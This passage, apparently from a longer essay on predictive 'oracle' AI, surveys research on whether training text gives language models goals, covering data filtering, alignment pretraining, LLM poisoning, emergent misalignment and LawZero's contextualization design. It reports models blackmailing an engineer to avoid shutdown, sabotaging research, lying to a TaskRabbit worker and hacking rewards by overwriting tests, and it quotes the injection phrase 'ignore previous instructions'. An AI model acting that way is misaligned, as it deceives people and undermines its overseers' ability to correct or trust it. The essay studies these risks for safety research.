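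An oracle built from a text predictor that could factor 8633 would still give wrong answers when continuing a struggling pupil's homework, because the pupil would write wrong answers. Similarly, the planning ability that appears in its text depends on both what the network can do and which author it infers from the prompt. A prompt that suggests a brilliant strategist may bring out much more planning ability than one that suggests a bored clerk, so poor plans under one prompt are weak evidence that the network can't produce good ones.

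### Planning that prediction has to learn

Chess can be used to test whether a network can absorb planning through prediction. The game has too many lines of play to search them all and too many positions to memorize, so the strongest engines search through possible moves and use a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict an engine's evaluations. The trained network could then choose good moves without searching. "Amortized" means that the planning work is done during training, after which the network estimates in one pass what the engine finds by looking ahead.

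In such a system, the network estimates how good each move is, and a separate instruction selects the move with the highest value. If a programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the same network would help the program lose. Knowledge of how to win can therefore be separated from any attempt to win, as Karnofsky thought it could in ordinary software. The experiment doesn't show that the network looks ahead internally, since it may recognize good positions another way. The network also learned from the scores of an engine built to win, which are much clearer evidence about good plans than ordinary writing.

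In 2025, Anthropic researchers found more direct evidence that a language model can look ahead. They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features representing the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". So a model that produces one word at a time can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. However, the model was looking only a few words ahead, and its target was a rhyme rather than an outcome in the world. It had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show whether training on prediction alone would produce this behaviour.

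Andreas noted in 2022 that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each word, whereas standard planning algorithms explore branching possibilities for as long as they need. Models can get round part of this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, as GPT-4 did in its monologue. Andreas objected that these steps used up space in a context of a few thousand words, but writing out long chains of reasoning before an answer has since become routine. A planner built this way exists partly in the text the model writes, so someone who looked only at a single pass through the network could miss it.

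Recent interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, suggests that a network can use the same concepts to predict people's behaviour and to produce an assistant's. One method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity down into features that each respond to a recognizable theme. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model usually still work after post-training, which suggests that post-training keeps many of the concepts the network had already learned. They also describe features for secrecy, sycophancy and sarcasm that are active when the network processes text about people who display the trait. If researchers activate one of these features artificially, the Assistant displays the trait too.

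This is good evidence for the third premise of the critics' argument, that a system able to model goals and plans can reproduce them. The evidence for character traits is stronger than the evidence for long-range plans, and much of it comes from companies studying their own models. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully their account explains assistants' behavior.

### A weather model doesn't want rain

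Defenders of non-agentic prediction can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a weather model predicts rain without wanting it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes an early version of this argument about language models, saying that a model produces output only when someone prompts it, has "no will or intent of its own", and typically gets its intent from the human operator.

This holds up well as a claim about the predictor as a whole. One can test a pre-trained network for the kind of preference Fornasiere and colleagues have in mind by asking it to continue a dealer's letter arguing for a high price, and then a buyer's letter arguing for a low one. A good predictor will argue competently in both, and will just as readily continue a news report about the dealer's arrest. If the network itself preferred high prices, the buyer's letter should be weaker than one would expect from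 the training text. The ordinary prediction loss doesn't push the network towards such a preference, because nobody sends the letters during training and scores the network on the price.

The reply cannot rest only on the fact that a system was trained to predict, since that does not rule out goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares such systems to the brain. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections, and people have goals. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* includes a table that translates between the vocabularies of simulators and predictive coding, matching the simulator to the brain's generative model. The comparison is only partial, since brains also control bodies, and evolution selected them for survival. It refutes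 the argument from the training objective but gives no positive reason to think that a text predictor has goals. Whether an inner optimizer could arise during training is a separate question.

The weather comparison fails for the text that the system emits, because a language model's output is the same kind of thing as what it predicts, while a weather model only outputs numbers about rain. Once the program has sampled a predicted threat, the page contains a threat that will frighten the recipient as much as one that a person wrote. A weather model would be comparable only if somebody connected it to cloud-seeding aircraft that brought about whatever it forecast.

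The claim that the operator supplies the intent also needs qualifying. In the TaskRabbit case, people supplied the task, but the model added the lie, and the Bing user had not asked to be told that his survival came second. A model's output may thus reflect intentions that came from the training text rather than from the operator. Those intentions need not come from human authors either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats predicting text written by other AI systems as a separate danger.

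The reply regains much of its force if nobody samples text from the system's predictions. A system that reports a 40 percent chance that a dealer would lie about the mileage has modelled the dealer's goal without writing the lie. Reporting that number isn't an attempt to make the sale, though the number can still influence whoever reads it.

Finished assistants are harder to classify, because post-training makes the same character appear in almost every conversation. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In one, the network is like an operating system that only runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to that character. In the other, which people often draw as a masked monster, the network has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. The weather reply contradicts the second picture and is compatible with the first. Even if the first picture is right, anyone who deploys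 the system as an oracle gets answers from a persistent character whose aims depend partly on the people and machines described in the training text.

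## Choosing and filtering the training text

If an assistant's aims depend partly on the people and machines described in its training text, a builder may be able to change those aims by changing the text. The builder can keep text about agents and rely on later training to deal with it, remove some of it, add counterexamples, or train only on material with no people in it.

What to filter out depends on which text seems dangerous. Stories about rogue computers and research papers on deceptive AI make up a small part of the web, and a filter can find most of them. Most of the rest is text by and about people who want things. Almost all the experiments so far have varied the text about AI, which is much easier to vary.

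### More and less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage called midtraining. The control model got ordinary text in both stages. For a second model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents that discuss AI or negatively portray intelligent non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000, and they repeated other documents to fill the gap.

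Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents written by other language models. In one set, an AI system faces a tempting opportunity and takes it, while in the other it declines. The documents imitate news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the training text of the last two models included thousands of synthetic documents matching each one. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

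The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the last two rows, the synthetic documents appeared only after midtraining, as half of an extra billion training tokens. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
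|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even with all the bad examples left in. Doing both brought the rate down to 4 percent on the article questions before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had little to base its answers on, because its training data contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. Many of the added documents describe the tempting option and give reasons for refusing it.

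The control model's 45 percent may reflect confusion more than any leaning towards misbehaviour, because a model that picked at random would score 50 percent. Confusion can't explain the 9 percent or the 74 percent, though, so the added documents clearly had an effect. That effect is narrower than it appears from the percentages, because the documents and the questions are both about an AI facing a well-known kind of temptation, and even the textbook questions belong to the same family. The models were also too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each mix. They measured which option a model picks for an AI assistant on a multiple-choice test, and a model with an email account might behave differently.

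The benefit of the good examples survived post-training. The effect of the bad examples depended on when they appeared. The model did worse than the control when they were added at the end (43 percent against 34), but better when they were added throughout (21 percent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If they are right, removing every bad example would make post-training harder.

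None of these changes to the training text reduced ability much. After post-training, the control model averaged 49 percent on seven capability tests, the filtered model 48 percent, and the models with good examples 45 to 47 percent.

In separate runs, the researchers added public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a happy and steadfast AI companion. The novels had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because most of a novel is plot and scenery or because the dilemma documents were so similar to the test.

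### What a filter misses

Suppose a builder has a million documents, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, describe misbehaving AI. A filter that catches 95 percent of these removes 9,500 and leaves 500. If it also mistakenly removes 2 percent of the other 990,000 documents, it discards 19,800 harmless ones, about two-thirds of everything it removes.

Whether the remaining 500 bad documents matter depends partly on what else is left. When a predictor continues a story about an AI, its output depends on how AIs in such stories usually behave, and the size of the whole collection has little effect. If the collection also had 10,000 documents describing AI behaving well, half of its documents about AI would be bad. A filter that removed 95 percent of the bad ones and none of the good ones would cut that share to under 5 percent. A filter that removed 95 percent of all documents about AI would leave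 500 bad and 500 good, so the share would stay at 50 percent. Leaving everything in and adding 90,000 good documents would cut it to 9 percent. Networks don't learn by simple counting, so these shares aren't forecasts, but they may help explain why adding examples worked better than the blocklist, which removed discussion of AI in general.

Five hundred documents could also be enough to affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents written for the purpose could plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text surrounded them. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and ordinary stories about robots, which aren't designed to plant anything, are less potent. Still, a builder can't assume that 500 documents are harmless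 just because there are a million others.

Filtering works much better against specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. (Tice and colleagues took their control model from this project.) A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected only by post-training.

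Filtering the training text seems unlikely to remove a model's ability to deceive or plan. Detailed laboratory knowledge is easier to filter out, because it is in relatively few documents and a model can't easily work it out from the others. Deception appears in novels, court reports, histories of war and advice columns, so a filter thorough enough to remove it would also remove much of the useful text.

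O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing facts when they were included in the prompt. An oracle that searches the web may well pull the removed text into its prompt.

### Documents about cheating

Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI making particular choices. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss a behaviour can also have some effect. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the person who set the task didn't intend, such as overwriting the tests a program is supposed to pass.

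The researchers, at Anthropic, continued training several pre-trained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set, of 150 million tokens, described Anthropic's assistant Claude as a system that always hacks its reward when it can, while the other, of 92 million tokens, described it as never doing so. Neither set contained a demonstration, and both used words such as "reward" about equally often, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a difference between the resulting models.

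In the largest model, whose size is undisclosed, the rate of reward hacking on a set of office-style tasks went from 4.7 percent to 9.1 percent after training on the first set of documents, or to 3.5 percent after training on the second. In a model from the Haiku line, it went from 4.1 percent to 7.2 or 2.9 percent, respectively. The documents about cheating had no such effect on the second-largest model, and the researchers didn't know why. The most blatant cheating stayed very rare. The Haiku model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09 percent of coding tasks, compared with 0.02 percent for the control.

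Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and deception returned to normal in all but one condition. Some smaller effects, such as a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics, remained after some kinds of post-training. The researchers also took models that had stopped talking about reward after post-training and trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All of them hacked more. The models that had seen the documents about cheating also reasoned about reward much more often than the others, so post-training had apparently hidden part of the effect without removing it.

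### Larger models and later training

For more capable systems, the evidence is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might have obscured differences between them.

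The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had about the same effect, and both models did at least as well as the control. Average results didn't differ significantly on tasks where the model acts for itself, such as coding problems it could solve only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that any document about AI misbehaviour, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. Most of the original effect didn't carry over to this test, which is the closest thing to a replication at larger scale, though it covered only one kind of document and a fairly small amount of it.

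Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result with a different kind of document, one that explains the developer's specification for the model's behaviour. They trained two models on documents about different specifications, then fine-tuned both on identical examples. The models ended up with different values because the documents had influenced what each model learned from the examples. This suggests that such documents can determine how a model generalises when the examples are ambiguous.

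Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how fragile that influence is. In their invented shipping world, a dispatcher can assign crews according to a fair charter or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

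The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 percent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but when asked about the charter in conversation, it still described and endorsed it about as readily as before. Similarly, a smaller model that learned the task by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew.

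Documents also taught rules poorly when the fine-tuning never demonstrated them. With fine-tuning alone, the large model followed two such rules 19 percent of the time. Adding documents about the charter raised this to 53 percent, but the gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simple and that AI companies may have better methods. Even so, a builder who adds good examples to the training text should expect a small number of contrary examples later to undo much of their effect.

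### Science fiction and blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The company has since attributed much of this behavior to stories, and The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

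Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with almost no cases in which the model used tools to act. They think that when the model faced a situation unlike its safety training, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued with what an AI in such a story would do. They tested part of this explanation by changing the AI's name in a scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

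They also tried counterexamples, stories about an AI that behaves admirably in situations unrelated to the tests. These reduced misbehaviour even at 14 million tokens. A larger set that combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They report that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

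This is good evidence that stories can change how a capable model behaves. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, since good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its source. Testing this directly would require removing the science fiction, pre-training the model again and seeing whether the blackmail goes away, which is very expensive for a model of this size.

The result also seems at odds with OpenAI's, where descriptive documents made little difference by the end, and with Tice and colleagues' poor results with fiction. The findings don't contradict one another, because the three teams used different documents, models, post-training and tests. The content of the documents could plausibly explain the difference. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptation, misbehaviour fell only from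 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. Examples that include reasons may carry over to new situations better than examples of good conduct alone, though nobody has yet compared the two across all three teams' tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can undo the careful selection of pre-training text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the security hole. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as its thoughts on humans and AI. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

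In the control conditions, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The difference between the two insecure-code cases was the context in which the assistant supplied the code. An assistant that slips security holes into a beginner's program is probably malicious, whereas one that writes them for a class is being helpful. The network seems to have inferred what sort of character would give such answers and then imitated that character elsewhere. This fits what Andreas found with the invented encyclopedia.

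Later training on harmless conversations can hide broad misalignment from ordinary tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and then fine-tuned on helpful and harmless conversations. As the number of harmless examples grew, the models gave fewer misaligned answers to the standard questions, but a coding cue in the prompt still brought those answers back. This happened with two different sources of harmless conversations.

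Removing every example of bad behaviour from the fine-tuning data may not prevent a model from behaving badly. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can produce unsafe or privacy-violating answers even when every example is appropriate in its own context. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's assistant should discuss a patient's records with the patient's doctor. A filter that checks each conversation separately would keep these conversations, but a model trained on them might discuss a patient's records with a stranger.

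Choosing the earlier text differently offers only partial protection. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent this kind of spread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had better results with documents that use an invented marker to set some behaviour apart from the rest. Models trained on these documents misbehaved less after fine-tuning on risky advice, even when the documents dealt with other kinds of misbehaviour. Adding more documents didn't always increase the protection.

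### Characters and the predictor's own goals

All these experiments measure what a model does when it speaks or acts as a character, usually an AI assistant. They are good evidence that descriptions of AI can change how that character behaves. Two results tie the effect most closely to the character. Claude's behaviour changed when the AI in the story had a different name, even though the network and the temptation were the same. And when Tice and colleagues added stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, the model behaved somewhat better if the prompt told it to be that being.

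If the predictor had a goal of its own, the goal would have to show up whichever character was speaking. A preference for high prices, for example, would appear in both the car dealer's letter and the buyer's. A higher rate of misaligned choices under the instruction "you are an AI" can't establish that the predictor has such a goal, because a predictor that had simply learned that fictional AIs resist being switched off would make the same choices. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning test comes closest to establishing one, since the documents affected what the models later learned to reason about. But the reinforcement learning rewarded results, so the test can't show that a goal arises from prediction alone.

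The experiments also don't show that a builder can filter agents out of the training text. Tice and colleagues trained their filtered model on hundreds of billions of tokens of human writing, which included many examples of people lying and trying to preserve themselves. The model still chose the misaligned option 31 percent of the time.

Some researchers think the human part of the training text matters most. In *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, Lu and Bengio (2026) suggest that imitating human drives in pre-training could explain misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal, such as an AI breaking safety rules to protect another AI. They also quote an agent from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that justified attacking outside computers partly by saying that its peers were doing it. People reason like this too, but the resemblance doesn't show where the agent's reasoning came from. A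 controlled experiment would have to remove descriptions of human loyalty and self-preservation from the training text, which would probably also remove most of the material on history, law and medicine.

### Training without people

The most thorough proposal is to remove people from the training text altogether. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argued for at least exploring AI systems that don't model humans. Their main reason is that if a system designs something without knowing anything about its reviewers, the reviewers' judgment is independent evidence about the design. If the system can predict what the reviewers will approve, their judgment may no longer be independent.

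Suppose engineers miss the flaw in 5 percent of flawed bridge designs. If a system has no information about the engineers, a flawed design it produces will get past them one time in 20. Now suppose the system can predict the engineers' reactions, produces 100 flawed designs and submits the one they are most likely to approve. It will almost certainly submit one of the five or so whose flaw they miss. The engineers' approval is then nearly worthless as a check, even though they are as good at spotting flaws as before.

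Kumar and Garrabrant gave other reasons. A system with a slightly wrong model of what people want might do something worse to them than a system that ignored them would. A very detailed simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer. And since humans are agents, a network that models them in detail may end up with parts that work like agents. This last reason is a stronger version of the critics' argument from training data, and they offered it as a risk, not an observed result.

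They acknowledged that a system knowing nothing about people will have trouble working out what a request means, and that it's unclear how such a system would be used to make the future go well. Information about people also gets into the training text indirectly. Even a list of engineering problems reflects what the people who compiled it needed and found difficult.

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a powerful system only on mathematics, science and engineering, and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't modelling humans. The hope is that a system that doesn't know people exist won't work out how to deceive them. Such a system might design materials or prove theorems, but it couldn't do the many jobs that depend on understanding people. Developers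 who wanted those jobs done would build a different system.

Scientific papers also reflect the goals of the researchers who write them, such as persuading referees, claiming credit and winning grants. Raw data contains far fewer traces of such goals. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, comes close to a science-only oracle, but it answers only one kind of question. Answering a wider range of questions would require more of the human-written explanations that connect one set of data with another.

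Removing people from the training text doesn't remove goals either. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and it still selects moves to win. If developers rewarded a science-only system for solving problems, it could learn to search for high scores in the same way, even if it had never encountered a human plan. Science-only text removes examples of human deception and makes it harder for the system to plan around its reviewers, but the training objective remains a separate source of goals.

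STEM AI therefore suits developers who need answers about subjects such as proteins or proofs. An oracle that answers questions about medicine, economics or law needs training text about people, and no filter tested so far can separate the useful knowledge in that text from its writers' aims. LawZero proposes keeping the text but changing its form. For example, a company's claim that its product is safe would enter the training data as a record that the company made the claim.

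## Recording who said what instead of imitating it

A company's announcement that its product is safe may be weak evidence that it is. In pre-training, a language model learns to produce such announcements in suitable contexts, and its loss does not distinguish the claim from the fact. LawZero wants its Scientist AI to distinguish the two. Before training, a program would convert all the text into records of who said what. A predictor would then learn to estimate which claims are true.

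Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in April 2026 that his basic intuitions about the design were almost two years old. He announced LawZero in June 2025, citing evidence of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in leading models (Fortune, 2025). Most earlier work on oracles was about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called the treatment of data a "truthification pipeline", but LawZero now calls it contextualization. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

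### Two kinds of record

The design works with statements, meaning sentences that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, even though nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" aren't statements, but adding context turns them into statements, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" and "Yoshua prefers red to other colors".

Contextualization turns each piece of raw data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven result. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something, along with the venue and date. Anything that isn't clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof becomes a communication act. A newspaper's report of a thermometer reading is therefore a communication act, even though the reading itself is a factual observation.

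The truth of the reported claim becomes a hidden variable, which the system never observes directly and has to estimate from the records. The variable's name is the claim without its source, such as "The product is safe". The pipeline phrases measurements in the same factual way, so a user can later ask about the product itself rather than what people say about it.

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the system can learn something true even from a false sentence. The Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If the conversion works, the training data contains only true statements, however many falsehoods people have published.

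The line between verified facts and communication acts is less clear than it looks from their definitions. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact that belongs in factual phrasing, but they also want scientific theories to enter as communication acts, so that the system can disagree with the current consensus. Astronomers inferred the Earth's orbit from many observations, so somebody has to decide which scientific conclusions are settled enough to count as observed. That decision is much harder for the long-term effects of a drug than for the Earth's orbit.

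### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a question of the form "How likely is y, given x?" and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number it should return is

P(y | x, D)

where D is the whole set of records. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of causal models (descriptions of what causes what), favouring the shorter ones, and updating on every record by Bayes' rule. No computer can carry out that calculation, so the network approximates it.

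Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and the starting assumptions but not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. Training must also satisfy consequence invariance, which forbids selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

The Explainer is a second trained component, which proposes statements that might help answer the question. Its output resembles the written reasoning of a current language model, except that the Predictor assigns a probability to every step. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor may be able to give a more confident answer once it has assessed the sketch. With a single proposed statement z, the calculation is

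P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) · P(y | x, not z)

Many statements produce too many combinations to add up, so the system samples a few combinations and averages the results. It can show the user the sampled statements as well as the final number.

The Explainer can propose nonsense because the Predictor evaluates every proposal. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and compare them to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier in computer science. The only required proposal is "X is true", which the Explainer must include among the possible explanations whenever a communication act asserts X. Without this rule, the network might learn to predict who says what without estimating whether any of it is true.

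### A Flat Earth claim

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the conversion with the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. According to the FAQ, the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, which would make objects seem to fall even without gravity.

A next-word predictor trained on this page learns to give "upward" a high probability after "The Earth is constantly accelerating". It also learns what kind of page contains such sentences, so it may never produce this one in an answer about satellites. But its loss doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of flat-Earth text. A model trained on it would repeat the claim that the Earth is flat, and each additional copy would make the error harder to fix.

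The contextualized dataset would instead record that the society's list included this claim in 2025. The Explainer has to propose hypothesis A, that the Earth really is accelerating upward. It might also propose hypothesis B, that the society's members believe in a flat Earth and need a way to explain why things fall.

Suppose the Predictor initially gives A a probability of 1 percent. The society might well publish the claim if A were true, but it would be just as likely to publish it if A were false, because B is enough to explain the publication. The record therefore leaves A at 1 percent and raises the probability of B.

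Measurements can then count against A. Measured gravity is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² near the poles, but it would be the same everywhere on a rigid disc accelerating upward. If such a difference is a thousand times less likely if A is true than if it is false, the probability of A falls to about 1 in 100,000. The Predictor can now answer "almost certainly not" when asked whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and "almost certainly" when asked whether the society says it is.

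Fornasiere and colleagues say that each new flat-Earth post would only teach the system more about the people who write such posts, "without necessarily" making it agree with them. But the Predictor could come to agree if it treated every post as separate evidence. Suppose it took each post to be just 1 percent more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. After 1,000 posts, the odds would have grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a claim that started at 1 percent would stand at 99.5 percent. To avoid this mistake, the Predictor has to work out that the posts copy one another. The sources and dates in the records make that possible, but the network still has to learn to do it.

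### A plan and a motive

The flat-Earth example is about a false belief, but critics of oracles worry more about text in which people pursue goals. In an invented example of such text, a bookkeeper named Dana Reyes writes to a colleague on 3 March: "I'm going to tell the auditors the records were lost, because I can't afford to lose this job."

A next-word predictor learns from this email how a frightened employee describes a plan to deceive someone. From many similar emails, it also learns what tends to come next, such as a request to keep quiet or a letter to the auditors. Sampling from the predictor may therefore produce both the plan and the letter.

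The contextualized record is that Dana Reyes wrote these words to a colleague on 3 March. She makes two claims in the email, that she is going to tell the auditors the records were lost and that she can't afford to lose her job, and the Explainer has to propose that each is true. She never tells her colleague that the records really were lost, so the Explainer can propose that but doesn't have to. It could also propose that she intends to mislead the auditors. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer how likely they are.

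Suppose a user asks whether Reyes told the auditors that the records were lost. The Predictor might estimate a 90 percent chance that she intended to, allowing for the possibility that she was joking. It might then estimate a 70 percent chance that she told them if she intended to, and a 5 percent chance if she didn't. The answer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635, or about 64 percent. The calculation uses both her plan and her motive, but the Predictor only outputs a probability and doesn't write a letter to the auditors.

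Training adjusts how much probability the Predictor assigns to these same hypotheses. Suppose the dataset also contains the auditors' report of 20 March, in which they write that Reyes told them the records were lost. This report is much more probable if she meant what she wrote, so training pushes the Predictor to give such intentions more weight in similar emails. The network should therefore learn about people's intentions from what they later say and do.

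The Predictor could still be used to write the letter, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization keeps all the information in the original text, so the Predictor could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions. For a letter that begins "Dear auditors, I regret to", a program could query the Predictor for the probability that the next word is "inform", then do the same for every other word in the vocabulary. This would give the program the same kind of next-word probabilities a language model produces, and by sampling from them it would write the letter containing Reyes's lie.

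They offer this as a reason to think the design keeps all of a language model's predictive power, but they haven't tested it. The same point also supports the critics' third premise, that a system able to model plans can reproduce them. Contextualization changes what the system does by default. A language model writes the letter when someone types its opening words, while the Predictor does so only if someone builds a loop around it and asks a long series of odd questions. This is a useful safeguard for a builder who controls the questions, but it won't stop a user with unrestricted access.

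The system treats commands in the text the same way as plans. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that the page contained those words and has no reason to obey them. If someone plants a document to spread a falsehood, the system treats the document as evidence that some source made the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against both kinds of attack, but not against an attack on the program that converts the text into these records.

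### When nearly all the evidence is testimony

Measurements and proofs are common in physics and mathematics, but in history, politics and office life, nearly every record would be a communication act. The Predictor would therefore encounter observed facts mostly in scientific subjects, yet it would also have to answer factually phrased questions about matters such as why a minister resigned. It might not learn to use factual phrasing correctly outside the sciences.

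Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory hypothesis gives the network practice in every subject, because it must estimate whether each claim anyone makes is true. They also expect facts to explain testimony better than other testimony does, since a single fact can account for many reports. Suppose ten laboratories independently report that a compound melts at 135 °C. If it does, and each laboratory measures this correctly 90 percent of the time, the chance that all ten report 135 °C is about 35 percent. If it doesn't, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting 135 °C by mistake, the chance is 1 in 10²⁰.

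The reply also depends on words keeping their meanings across subjects. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said the system could generalize to properties of the world it had never observed, because it would have seen other properties expressed in the same language.

The laboratory argument is strong because the laboratories can make their mistakes independently. Newspapers that repeat a minister's official explanation are more like the flat-Earth posts. "The minister was ill" would explain the articles, but so would "The minister's office said so, and the papers printed it". Other records might help, such as one showing that the minister started a demanding job a month later. Without them, the right answer is an intermediate probability, and a careful historian couldn't do better. A very confident answer based only on repeated testimony would show that contextualization had failed, but a wrong or uncertain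 answer wouldn't by itself.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the arguments about explanation and language are premises that need testing. They suggest asking about the same claim in both phrasings, checking whether paraphrases and translations get the same answer, and trying factual phrasing in fields where the training data is mostly testimony.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

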